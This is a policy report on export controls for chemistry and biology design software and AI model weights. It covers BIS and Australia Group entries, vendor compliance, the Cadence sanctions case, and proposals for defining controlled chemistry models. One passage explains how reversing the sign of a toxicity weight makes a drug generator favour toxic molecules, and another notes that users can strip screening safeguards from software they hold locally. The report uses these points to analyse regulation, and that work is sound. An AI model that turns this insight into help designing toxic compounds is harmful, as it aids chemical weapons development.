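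BIS was concerned that software for the machines could help someone produce a pathogen or toxin without obtaining controlled genetic material. In November 2018 it asked for public comments on emerging technologies and received 36 on biotechnology, none specifically about this software. It still proposed a control on 6 November 2020, acknowledging that the control would apply only in the United States unless the AG adopted a comparable one.

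Within a year, AG participants had agreed to the control at a virtual implementation meeting in May 2021 and completed the silence procedure on 6 August. The US rule took effect on 5 October 2021 and created entry 2D352, which covers software that is designed for the listed machines and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

Software must meet both conditions to be controlled. A machine's basic operating program does not qualify if it cannot design anything. A general program for editing DNA sequences, or an AI model that proposes new toxin sequences, does not qualify if its developer did not design it for a listed machine. The control therefore applies at the point where a digital design becomes a physical strand, and does not cover most biological design software.

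Four respondents commented on the proposal. One objected to the words "capable of" because an exporter might not know everything its product could do. BIS answered that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow. Hardly any vendor would design a product for that purpose, but "capable of" on its own could cover a huge number of programs. The broad wording is tolerable in 2D352 because the entry covers only software for the listed machine.

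Another respondent supported the control because they feared that people with easy access to the operating software of benchtop machines could learn to get round its screening. Some of these machines can check an order for dangerous sequences before making it. The argument also applies to hosted chemistry tools, because a user who obtains the program can study and remove safeguards that would otherwise stay on the provider's server.

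BIS expected the rule to add no more than 15 licence applications a year, about six of them from small businesses. It estimated that the extra paperwork would take all exporters combined less than eight hours a year, at a cost of $230. That estimate covers only the time spent submitting applications. A university or company would also have to find out whether its software was covered and whether any foreign staff or students had access to it. BIS expected applications for deemed exports because many American university and military laboratories used the software.

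Listing the program under 2D352 also controlled information about how to make it, because entry 2E001 already covered technology for developing most software in that part of the American list. An entry for chemistry models could have the same effect. Unpublished training methods, and perhaps some unpublished training data, might then need an export licence even if the finished model never left the country.

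### Peptide synthesizers and laboratory equipment

The next case took longer and led to an entry for equipment rather than software. In September 2022 BIS proposed a control on automated peptide synthesizers, which join amino acids into short chains called peptides. The AG agreed at its 2024 plenary to control them, and the American rule took effect on 23 December 2024, more than two years after the proposal.

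The control was a response to measurable improvements in peptide synthesizers. The Federal Register notes that the machines had become faster and could make chains of more than 100 amino acids. Most of the protein toxins on the American list are longer than that, and average about 300. The AG's entry covers partly or fully automated machines that can make at least 1 millimole (a measure of the number of molecules) of peptide. A technical note explains how to calculate this amount from the largest reaction vessels that fit the machine, including when it makes several peptides in parallel.

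The AG's entry for peptide synthesizers is on its biological equipment list, but peptide synthesis is ordinary chemistry, so the AG already controls an automated machine for chemical synthesis. Unlike the entry for gene-synthesis machines, the peptide synthesizer entry has no software clause. Neither the program that operates a listed peptide synthesizer nor a model that designs toxic peptides is listed.

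AI was a more direct concern in another American rule. In January 2025 BIS created entry 3A069 for advanced flow cytometers, which measure many characteristics of individual cells, and for certain mass spectrometers designed to study whole proteins. BIS was partly concerned that these machines generate large amounts of high-quality biological data suitable for training AI and biological design tools. It issued the control as an interim rule and invited comments afterwards. Neither machine appears on the AG's October 2025 biological equipment list.

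Controlling the source of training data avoids the need to define a dangerous model. This approach works best when the data are scarce and only a few instruments can produce them. It is less promising for chemistry, because controls on new instruments cannot remove the toxicity measurements already in public databases. Such controls might still slow the collection of data on unusual compounds.

### The rise and removal of 4E091

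In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also made its only attempt to put model weights themselves on the control list. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any country. In the rule, BIS warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds could provide protocols and troubleshooting advice that would help non-experts make chemical weapons.

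However, entry 4E091 selected models by the computing power used to train them, regardless of their capabilities in chemistry. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the threshold was 10²⁶ computational operations. A very large general-purpose model could exceed it and might be quite capable in chemistry. A dedicated generative chemistry model typically needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power, so a model like the one in the 2022 experiment would have been far below the threshold.

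The entry did not cover open weights, which anyone can download. It also excluded the weights of any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open one, even if its training exceeded the threshold. The control would therefore have narrowed whenever a developer released a stronger open model. That developer could have been a foreign company, and BIS would have had no say in the release.

An exception allowed companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries to export closed weights above these limits without an individual licence, unless the destination was under an arms embargo. The rule governed where companies kept the weights and the powerful chips needed for training. BIS imposed no new restrictions on foreign customers using a model through an application or programming interface.

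The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Some sources say BIS "rescinded" the rule, while others say BIS did not enforce it. Both descriptions are correct, but for different dates.

Some of the confusion comes from the announcement itself, which BIS published in two versions. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that BIS wrote on the web page that the department had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect. It also found that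 the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that was expected to rescind parts of the framework, but it withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came in the November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips. Morrison Foerster confirms that this rule removed 4E091, effective 19 November, but kept some of the 2025 provisions on chips.

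The entry is therefore no longer in force. Companies formally needed a licence or an exception for covered weights from 15 May 2025 until the entry was removed, but the Bureau of Industry and Security states that it never enforced the rule. No current American entry controls weights merely because a developer used a lot of computing power to train the model.

### How a chemistry model compares

| Entry | Connection to hardware | Main technical test | International agreement before the US rule |
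|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-synthesis software (2D352) | Designed for a listed machine | Can design and build genetic elements | Yes, AG in 2021 |
| Peptide synthesizers | The entry covers the machine | 1 millimole or more | Yes, AG in 2024 |
| Laboratory equipment (3A069) | The entry covers the machines | Technical features of each machine | No |
| Geospatial AI software (0D521) | None | Four functions together | No |
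| Model weights (4E091, removed) | None | More than 10²⁶ training operations | No |

Both entries that the Australia Group agreed to depend on a machine that officials can identify and inspect. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because governments that already control a machine only have to agree that its software adds to the risk. Without a machine, they have to agree on what makes one program more dangerous than another.

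A typical generative chemistry model has no equivalent of the gene synthesizer, because no single instrument can make whatever small molecule a user enters, as a synthesizer does for DNA within its limits. Software that plans syntheses and sends them straight to an automated reactor comes closer to the biological precedent, since it could have a physical connection similar to the one in 2D352. The Australia Group would have to decide which automated reactors to list.

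Measurement can also cause disagreement, even when a threshold is simple. AG participants were not all assessing toxic gas monitors against the concentration limit in the same way, so in 2023 they defined the lowest concentration a monitor can detect. In most cases, this is the concentration that gives a signal more than three times the standard deviation of readings from a blank sample. Exporters can now repeat the same test and get comparable results.

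Officials could measure a chemistry model's accuracy or training computation, but neither is a good measure of danger. A predictor that is very accurate on pesticides may be poor on nerve agents. Training computation is low for harmless and harmful chemistry models alike. Testing whether a model proposes known warfare agents is more relevant, but the result would depend on how the tester set the scoring and give little information about new agents.

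Controls are also easier to run when there are few suppliers. BIS expected at most 15 extra applications a year for gene-synthesis software, and only a handful of companies could train a model large enough to fall under 4E091. But generative chemistry models come from pharmaceutical companies, software firms and university groups in many countries. This would count against a broad entry under section 1758, since officials must consider development of the technology abroad and whether a control would limit its spread. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective for such reasons, which he says is why American agencies have imposed so few.

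That argument about AI software in general is weaker for a narrow class of models. Few organisations hold unpublished data on how to make or stabilise nerve agents, so a model trained on such data would have few suppliers and no obvious foreign substitute. Even so, the control would depend on the origin of the training data, which an official cannot determine from the model's weights. The exporter would have to keep reliable records, and the official would have to trust or audit them.

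### AI at the 2025 and 2026 plenaries

The Australia Group has discussed AI at its last two plenaries without publicly proposing a control-list entry. At the July 2025 meeting in Sydney, participants also discussed new ways of producing chemicals and the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. The group reported that it had revised some of its policies to keep up with emerging threats and technological change and had agreed to add items to the control lists, but it did not connect either step with AI.

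In June 2026, technical experts met during the Paris plenary to discuss the proliferation risks of new technologies, and the Australia Group again reported updates to its control lists. In both statements, the group also stressed effective controls on intangible transfers. Such controls would affect chemistry software even if the group never lists it.

The two statements' near-identical remarks on AI's benefits and risks are weak evidence of what happened at the meetings, because AG discussions are confidential and a chair's statement contains only what participants are willing to publish. BIS published its gene-synthesis proposal six months before the AG meeting that accepted it, and its peptide proposal almost two years before agreement. The public would probably get similar warning of a chemistry software entry that began in the United States under section 1758, which requires an opportunity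 for public comment. A proposal from another participant might stay private until the AG published a new list. The next intersessional meeting will be in Bratislava and the next plenary in Paris in mid-2027, and participants can use the silence procedure to complete a decision after either meeting.

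## How chemistry software companies comply and how breaches are found

No control list names molecule-design software, so a vendor complies mainly by confirming that no entry applies to its products, then checking who its customers are and where they will use the software.

### How a vendor classifies a product

An American vendor first decides whether a product is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Published software is not. Stony Brook University's *Export Control Guidance* tells researchers to check every program against the legal definition of "published", because some open-source software does not meet it. The Commerce Control List also excludes software that another agency controls exclusively, such as a munitions program, according to the eCFR.

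The vendor then compares the product with the list entries. If none fits, the product is EAR99, like the vast majority of American goods, according to Montclair State University's *ECCN (Export Control Classification Number)*.

The entries most likely to apply to a chemistry program concern encryption. According to JD Supra, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls a program's encryption function even when the same encryption is widely available. A hosted service that sends and stores data often falls under ECCN 5D002, for information-security software, unless it qualifies as a mass-market product or meets another exception. Mass-market products generally fall under the less restrictive ECCN 5D992. As a result, an administrative program can face stricter controls than a chemistry program. Montclair State lists attendance-verification software under 5D002, while the French company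 Dassault Systèmes classified a toolkit that helps predict the toxicity of drugs as EAR99.

That toolkit appears in an April 2021 product list from Dassault Systèmes (2021), which sells chemistry and laboratory software under the name BIOVIA. Its EAR99 products include the quantum-chemistry program TURBOMOLE and the chemistry tools in Pipeline Pilot, a program for building data-analysis workflows. The list also classifies an instructor-led course in Pipeline Pilot chemistry, which is sensible because training can transfer technology. Some of the company's graphics add-ons are classified as 5D992. An engineering tool for modelling composites is classified as 1D002, an entry for software used to develop certain composite materials. The American control list therefore covers one kind of materials-design software, though not because of chemical weapons.

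Dassault says these classifications are its own, accepts no liability for them and has no fixed schedule for updating them. The list is five years old, so it is weak evidence about the current version of any product. It is better evidence of how vendors apply the rules, and it is consistent with the wording of the entries, none of which covers a toxicity predictor.

The company also states that its software is free of list-based controls outside the United States because it falls under the General Software Note, the Wassenaar Arrangement's version of the mass-market exemption. That is a broad claim for a company that sells enterprise software, but its chemistry products need no exemption.

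Vendors that export from more than one region need more than one classification. Siemens, the German engineering company, publishes both EU and US classifications for its industrial software. The two can differ. For example, only the US list covers a plant-control program configured to make a listed precursor.

### What vendors ask customers to promise

Schrödinger's *End User License Agreement* (2025) covers the installed and hosted versions of the American company's molecular-modelling software. Customers must confirm that they are not nationals or residents of a country under US export restrictions, or located in one. The agreement names Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea as examples. Customers must also confirm that they are not on a US list of denied parties, and promise not to use the software, or let anyone else use it, to develop, produce or use chemical weapons.

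A promise like this will not stop a weapons programme, but it gives the vendor grounds to end the contract. Schrödinger must normally give a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach, but it can terminate at once if the customer gives outsiders a machine-learning model trained on the software's output. The contract is stricter about copying than about exports, although export law would still forbid the vendor from supplying a customer it knew was working on weapons.

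The restriction on machine-learning models also keeps some weights subject to the EAR, because a customer who trains a generative chemistry model on Schrödinger's simulations cannot publish the weights without breaking the contract. For most models the practical burden is small, because the weights are EAR99. Universities are in an especially awkward position, because the non-commercial licence requires them to disclose their results publicly while the restriction forbids them to distribute a model trained on those results. The University of North Carolina's Research Computing group reproduces the restriction for its users.

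Schrödinger's export clause is stricter than the law in one respect. It forbids customers to provide the software to "a foreign national", with no exception for their own staff or students. Taken literally, this would stop an American university from letting a visiting German chemist use the program, although the EAR do not treat giving someone object code inside the United States as an export. The clause is probably meant to cover only people outside the customer's organisation, but its wording is not limited to them.

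Dassault also has to rely on intermediaries. Dassault Systèmes (2021) expects its distributors, agents and suppliers to comply with export and sanctions laws wherever they are, which matters because a distributor may be the only company in the chain that has met the customer. Under the 2026 Dassault Systèmes terms for BIOVIA products, customers may use the software only in the country for which they ordered it, although users can take it on business trips, subject to export laws.

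### Why sanctions affect more sales than the weapons lists

Sanctions and embargoes restrict far more sales of chemistry software than the weapons lists do, because sanctions and embargoes generally depend on the customer and the destination. For example, Enthought, an American maker of scientific software, lists EAR99 products that need no licence for most countries but are barred from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The United States lifted most of its trade embargo on Sudan in 2017, so Enthought either has not updated the list or is being very cautious.

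The US embargo on Iran covers services as well as goods, so a US company running a retrosynthesis service generally cannot accept a subscriber in Iran without authorisation, whether or not remote access counts as an export.

The restrictions on Russia cover specific types of software. In December 2023 the European Union banned supplying the Russian government and companies established in Russia with software for enterprise management or for industrial design and manufacturing. In 2024 the US Treasury prohibited support and cloud-based services for similar software, and BIS began to require licences for sending many such programs to Russia, even if they were EAR99. The drafters had in mind tools for designing machine parts and buildings, and a molecular-modelling package fits the wording poorly. A vendor should still check each component of a bundle, because a laboratory package might include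 software for managing a product from design to manufacture, which fits the wording much better.

Companies must also screen their customers against lists of restricted parties. The most important list for software exporters is BIS's Entity List, which names organisations that generally cannot receive American items without a licence. For many of them, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 software that other customers in the same country could buy without a licence.

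Software can automate part of this work. Revenera's *Treatment of Export Classification Control Numbers (ECCNs)* describes a download portal for software companies that matches each classification with the countries where customers may receive the product. A vendor can also limit a product to the United States and Canada. A country filter will not detect a listed organisation that orders under another name from a country where most sales are legal.

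### The exemption for informational materials

The Berman Amendment bars the president from using the statute behind most US sanctions to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, the Treasury's exemption for these materials covers work that already exists, but not work that someone creates or substantially alters for the customer.

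An American publisher can therefore sell a chemistry textbook to a reader in Iran, even if the book describes how to make toxic compounds. A hosted retrosynthesis tool is different because it creates a route in response to the user's query, which the Treasury would probably regard as a service. The exemption is also little help to vendors of ordinary commercial software, because the Treasury's Iran rules exclude software subject to the EAR from it.

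Public model weights are a harder case. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so that exclusion does not apply, and they exist before anyone downloads them. A court could still decide that a file made to be run by a computer is not informational material. The customer that sued over the June 2026 order to Anthropic argued that AI models qualify as informational material, and according to the Harvard essay, this is arguable for both the models and their outputs. The argument is stronger for a file that anyone can copy than for an answer generated on request.

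The amendment also allows controls that serve nonproliferation, so a chemist could not rely on it to send Iran an unpublished production method for a listed precursor.

### The Cadence case

Cadence Design Systems, the chip-design company that admitted supplying a restricted Chinese university, did so for five years under a name that was not on the Entity List. In September 2022, after the violations, Cadence completed its purchase of OpenEye, which makes molecular-design software for chemistry. OpenEye's *Announcing Release of 2026.2 Orion Small Molecule Discovery Suite* still describes the business as part of Cadence.

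The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in February 2015 because the university had used American components to build supercomputers that the United States believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply the university through a customer account called Central South CAD Center. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025), the account's recorded address, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the university's campus. Between 2015 and 2020 the subsidiary made 56 unlicensed sales and loans to this customer, worth about $45.3 million.

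The products were either EAR99 or in lightly controlled entries, and they needed a licence because of who was receiving them. An EAR99 molecular-modelling package sold to the same university would have needed one too.

Many employees had seen part of the evidence. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to call the customer by its alias in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. Technicians installed equipment on the campus, and one of them described the campus as military. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about the company in English, and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance executive suggested relying on the customer's payment history, and Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to it.

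The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* gives some reasons why the warnings had no effect. Until 2019 a single export control officer was responsible for the compliance programme. Cadence had trained its staff to report customers with links to the Chinese military, but the people who knew most about this customer had a financial reason not to. Some sales staff concealed the customer's identity from colleagues, and commissions that may have come from this account made up almost half of one employee's pay in 2020.

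In mid-2020 BIS announced changes to its controls on military end users, and Cadence's compliance staff responded by reviewing the company's Chinese customers. They found no public record that Central South CAD Center existed. Cadence's files contained university email addresses and showed that its hardware was on the campus. Cadence dropped the customer in September 2020.

Cadence then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with close links to the university. Phytium was legally separate and not yet on the Entity List, but some Cadence employees regarded the two as the same customer. Transferring the software and technology was a further violation because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were illegal.

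BIS sent Cadence a subpoena for records in February 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Information*, the document that set out the criminal charge, BIS sent an is-informed letter about the customer in November 2021, more than a year after Cadence stopped supplying it. BIS did not add the alias to the Entity List until June 2022, so a check of the customer's name against the list before then would have found no match.

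In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and serve three years' probation. The criminal penalties were $117.8 million and the civil penalty was $95.3 million, but each agency gave credit for part of what Cadence paid the other, which reduced the total to about $140 million. This consisted of $45.3 million in forfeiture, the full value of the 56 transactions, and about $47.7 million each in criminal fines and civil penalties.

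Cadence must conduct two audits of its export compliance, covering all its exports subject to the EAR for two consecutive years starting in September 2025. The reports are due to BIS in March 2027 and March 2028. As worded, the order appears to cover OpenEye's molecular-design software if Cadence still exports it during those years.

### Civil and criminal liability

BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if the company did not know it was breaking the rules, a standard called strict liability. Cadence's settlement, for example, covered downloads by three customers other than the university. The Russian chipmaker Mikron and the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC were added to the Entity List while they had access to Cadence's software. Cadence had procedures for ending business with such customers, but gaps in its systems let these three keep downloading programs at various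 times between 2016 and 2021.

BIS charged one violation for each company and did not allege that Cadence knew about the downloads. It treated the downloads as illegal exports even though most of the files were of little use to the customers, who had not received the keys to unlock them. Cadence settled, so no court tested this view, but it follows from the definition of export, which covers sending software abroad whether or not the recipient can run it.

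Chemistry vendors use similar locks. OpenEye requires a licence file for every application it supplies. A newly listed customer could not run the program if the vendor withheld this file, but the vendor would also have to close the customer's download account to avoid an unlicensed export.

Even under strict liability, section 744.4 of the EAR depends on knowledge or notice, so a vendor that unknowingly sells an EAR99 generator to a convincing front company for a weapons programme has not broken it. The licence requirements for listed items, embargoed countries and organisations on the Entity List generally apply regardless of what the exporter knows about the end use.

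For a criminal conviction in the Cadence case, the Department of Justice also had to show that the company acted knowingly and wilfully, which broadly means that it knew its conduct was unlawful. A company can be guilty through its employees, even if they hid the facts from its compliance department. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the American parent company pleaded guilty, although most of the detailed allegations concerned its Chinese subsidiary.

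### How breaches come to light

Customs officers can't check a download against its paperwork as they can a crate, so investigators depend mainly on records and on people willing to talk. A support engineer or credit manager, for example, may notice things about a customer that don't appear on an export form. At the end of *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security invites the public to report suspected violations through an online form or a hotline.

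Companies also disclose breaches voluntarily. Those that report their own wilful violations, cooperate and correct the problem may avoid prosecution, unless there are aggravating factors such as senior managers' involvement. Cadence did not report itself. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, it received only partial credit for cooperation because it did not take the initiative to hand over some communications or arrange interviews with some employees in China. Its fine was 20 percent below the legal maximum.

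BIS can also alert companies to suspicious customers. Paul, Weiss describes "red flag" letters, which warn of a risk that goods will be diverted, and is-informed letters, which can impose licence requirements. In May 2025 BIS sent is-informed letters to major suppliers of chip-design software, requiring licences for certain exports to China, and withdrew the requirement in July. A chemistry vendor that received such a letter would need to be able to stop downloads and automatic updates immediately.

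At the Australia Group's 2026 plenary, licensing and enforcement officials from different governments exchanged case studies and information on enforcement practices.

Licence audits can uncover problems too, although vendors mainly use them to find customers who have not paid for all their users. Schrödinger's customers must keep records of their use during the contract and for three years afterwards, and the company can inspect them once a year. An inspector counting licences might notice that the software is running at an undisclosed site or that an unknown organisation has access.

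Breaches involving chemistry software may be harder to detect than those in the Cadence case. Software-only sales made up only about $2.6 million of the $45.3 million, and some of the clearest evidence came from hardware, which technicians had to install and repair on a military campus. A vendor that supplies a modelling package by download has no reason to visit the customer, so it would have to detect the same deception from emails, payment details and network addresses.

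### What each kind of supplier can know

| | Desktop vendor | Hosted service | Anonymous repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | Usually the institution, but not every user | The account holder and payment details | At most an account name |
| Where the user is | The country of the order | The network address at each session | The network address at download |
| What the user is working on | Only what the user tells sales or support staff | Queries and answers, if staff may read them | Nothing |
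| What it can do after a warning | Withhold updates and new licences | Close the account | Remove the file, but not existing copies |

A desktop vendor usually has a contract with an identifiable customer. It may also ask questions for commercial reasons, and the answers help show whether the customer is genuine. For example, to keep commercial users from getting a cheap licence, OpenEye offers academic licences only to people who work at an accredited college or university and mainly intend to use the software for research or teaching there.

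The vendor may know much less about individual users. Stanford Libraries' *Software Licensed by the Science Library* lists Schrödinger programs as available to all current students, faculty and staff under a campus-wide licence. At the University of North Carolina, the programs check for a valid licence on the university's own server. Under such arrangements, the university can more easily find out who ran the software than the vendor can, but neither automatically learns which molecules that person studied.

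The provider of a hosted service can monitor far more, at least technically. The provider of a web-based design platform, such as OpenEye's Orion, could record each session and match suspicious queries to an account. However, users can disguise their location, and an account seldom reveals nationality, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

Confidentiality also limits what a provider's staff may read. Drug companies do not want a software supplier looking through their unpublished molecules. Under Schrödinger's agreement, customers' data is confidential, and only employees and agents who need it for the contract, such as for technical support, may see it. The agreement allows disclosure in response to a government order, so investigators who already suspect a customer could obtain the data. Routine searches for signs of weapons work would be harder to justify under those terms, unless the provider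 told customers about the monitoring when they signed up.

A repository that allows anonymous downloads has the least information. Its logs may show the network address from which a model was downloaded, but not who downloaded it, what they did with it or how many copies they passed on. If the weights count as published, the repository generally has no export violation to find or disclose, even when the downloader works for an organisation on the Entity List.

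## Proposals to extend controls to generative chemistry models

Several organisations want governments to control AI models more tightly than the current lists do. Their proposals would add list entries, set technical thresholds under US law, regulate model outputs, or clarify the existing rules. Most concern biology or large general-purpose models, so they often apply to molecule generators only by analogy.

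### New list entries

An Australia Group (AG) entry for design software or model weights would be the most direct extension. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) *The Strategist*, comes fairly close to proposing one. It urges the AG to prioritise its existing discussions of AI and suggests that Australia review its own controls on novel chemical molecules. However, the article is mainly about general-purpose models and offers no wording for an entry. A control on novel molecules would apply to designs, like those in Case C, but not to the models that generate them.

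SIPRI recommends new control-list entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, with facial recognition as its example, in the Wassenaar Arrangement or at EU level. The entries would include technical parameters to help exporters classify training data and models. An Australia Group entry for chemistry could also include such parameters.

Ekins, the chief executive of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and a co-author of the 2022 paper on the toxicity experiment, makes ten recommendations specifically for the field in the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The last is to regulate software in industry and academia to limit access to tools, knowledge and expertise, but it does not mention export controls. Most of the others are voluntary, such as a waiting list for new users, more ethics training, and a statement in each publication of how others could misuse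 the work. Ekins also asks whether restrictions on AI might be used in a broader attack on science. The slides list a talk to the Australia Group in Paris in June 2022, so officials there heard about the experiment within months of its publication.

Mayer Brown suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could act faster by publishing a control in its temporary 0Y521 series, once officials have identified the technical parameters of the AI models that concern them. This would give developers a shared understanding of the thresholds, which private letters to individual companies cannot do. The firm was responding to the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which concerned cyberattacks. A chemistry company would benefit in the same way, but someone would first have to choose the parameters.

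### Rules on outputs

The Law Reform Institute would focus on what models produce. It argues in Just Security that developers cannot reliably classify every answer as the model generates it, and that blocking every controlled subject would make the model far less useful, but developers who do neither risk breaking the law.

The institute recommends that governments focus on the most sensitive subjects and accept that no filter is perfect. Compliance standards would be strict for the most dangerous technologies and more flexible for ordinary dual-use items. Officials would consider whether foreign models can already produce the same information. They would also give developers incentives to build strong internal controls.

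The institute had frontier models with private weights in mind. In chemistry, its approach might mean screening rigorously for nerve-agent families and tolerating more errors with precursors that are also common industrial chemicals. A retrosynthesis provider could probably do this more easily than a general chatbot provider, because retrosynthesis tools return structures and reactions that software can compare with a list.

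### Guidance and voluntary measures

Brockmann recommends that the Australia Group (AG) give clearer guidance, particularly on intangible transfers and controls that do not depend on lists. The AG publishes a handbook to its control lists, produced by the United States, but no guidance on specific implementation problems. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group publish a good deal of such guidance. Brockmann also suggests guidance for start-ups in chemistry and biotechnology, including a model compliance programme. Such guidance would suit small developers of chemistry models, many of whom have no export control staff.

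SIPRI asks governments to explain when they consider a model "specially designed" or "required" for a controlled item. Agreed guidance would settle much of the uncertainty about model weights without a new list entry. But it could not extend the lists to a general molecule generator, because guidance can only interpret the existing wording.

The OPCW experts made 16 recommendations, none of them for an export control. They want the organisation to keep a list of vendors of synthesis-planning and related software, with special attention to public tools that do not verify users. They also recommend a list of indicators of misuse, which might include unusual query patterns on synthesis platforms and anonymised access for sensitive queries. These indicators would help exporters apply the catch-all controls. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's deputy representative to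 the organisation welcomed the report and the creation of a post for an AI adviser.

The OPCW experts also discussed three measures that vendors could take: verifying users, filtering out attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. They drew on a paper about biology, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield, MacKnight and colleagues, 2025), and said only that similar approaches "may be relevant" to chemistry vendors.

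### Defining a model by its purpose

Any new list entry has to define the models it covers. Drafters could base the definition on the developer's purpose, the model's performance in tests, its training data, or the computing power used to train it.

An illustrative entry based on purpose might cover "software or model weights specially designed or modified to generate chemicals with high acute toxicity to humans". This would include the toxicity-tuned generator in Case B, but also some tools that protect people. The OPCW experts recommend that the organisation explore AI tools for mapping chemicals similar to known warfare agents, so that it can prepare for new threats. A laboratory that built such a tool would need a licence to share it with many foreign partners.

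The same entry would miss an ordinary drug-discovery generator, even though its user can turn it into a toxicity-seeking one. Many generators rank molecules with a formula that can be simplified to:

score = predicted activity − *w* × predicted toxicity

The number *w* determines how much toxicity counts against a molecule. Suppose molecule X has a predicted activity of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.1, while molecule Y has an activity of 0.6 and a toxicity of 0.9. If *w* is 1, X scores 0.7 and Y scores −0.3, so the program ranks X higher. If the user changes *w* to −1, X scores 0.9 and Y scores 1.5, so the program ranks the more toxic molecule first. Urbina's team made essentially this change when it rewarded both activity and toxicity.

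The toxicity predictor is the same whether the score rewards or penalises toxicity. The generator's weights are also the same unless developers also use the score to retrain it, and even then an official cannot tell from the weights which way the score treated toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, describes these generative methods as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise".

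A model that predicts toxicity raises the same problem even without a generator. A toxicologist might rank a thousand compounds by predicted toxicity to decide which to avoid, and a poisoner could use the same ranking to choose the most toxic ones.

Drafters could answer the objection about protective tools by limiting the entry to software that the developer delivers with a setting that favors toxicity and targets a nerve-agent family. They could also exempt work for purposes that the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) permits. The drug-discovery generator would stay outside the entry, subject only to the catch-all controls. But an entry this narrow would add little, because the munitions lists already cover software specially designed to develop warfare agents.

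### Defining it by capability

A definition based on capability would use a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. An illustrative entry might cover "models that generate at least half of a confidential set of Schedule 1 chemicals among their 10,000 highest-scoring structures, using a specified toxicity score".

A threshold based on whether a model's best designs appear in a reference set avoids asking what the developer intended. But a good general-purpose drug generator might exceed the threshold because it searches widely and the tester's scoring steers it towards nerve agents. A model tuned to find a new class of poison could fall below it, because none of its best designs would be in the reference set. The test could not be applied to a retrosynthesis tool, which does not propose target molecules.

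Existing benchmarks do not solve this problem. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, a set of more than 30,000 samples covering chemical properties, legal uses, synthesis and attempts to get round safeguards. The benchmark tests language models, so it would be of little use for a generator that outputs only molecular structures. Governments would need different tests for different kinds of chemistry tool.

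Lawmakers have also tried to define dangerous capability in words. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, covered AI systems that perform very well at tasks posing a serious national security risk, or that "could foreseeably be modified" to do so. One such task it listed was substantially lowering the barrier to designing or synthesising chemical weapons. According to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), a House committee voted 43 to 3 in May 2024 to send an amended version to the full House. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

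Cremean objects that such a broad definition could cover harmless AI applications. The objection is particularly strong for chemistry because almost any molecule generator could foreseeably be modified by changing the sign of a score.

Officials could narrow the definition by comparing each model with what is already available. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* distinguishes controls based on capability from controls based on incremental risk, which apply only if a model materially expands what an adversary can do. A control list entry could therefore exclude any generator that performs no better on the benchmark than the best public one. This would exempt most ordinary chemistry software, but officials would have to repeat the comparison as public tools improved.

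Exporters could not use confidential tests to classify their own products, but if governments published the reference set, developers could adjust their models to score just below the threshold. An approved laboratory could instead run the test and tell the exporter only the result. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) recommended that the US AI Safety Institute develop a standard set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Its recommendations mainly concerned biological models, but chemistry exporters would need similar evaluations.

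### Defining it by training data

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* defines biological AI models as those trained on substantial quantities of biological data other than ordinary language, such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Copying this approach for chemistry would produce an entry for "models trained on substantial quantities of chemical structures". That entry would cover most property predictors, generators and retrosynthesis tools, even a model that only predicts the boiling points of solvents.

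A narrower entry might cover "weights trained on unpublished measurements of the toxicity, stability or synthesis of chemicals in a Schedule 1 family". The few organisations that hold such data would know it applied to them. However, the entry would wrongly include a protective laboratory's model for predicting how long a nerve agent contaminates a building, and it would miss the 2022 generator, which was trained on a public database that did not contain the warfare agents the model later generated.

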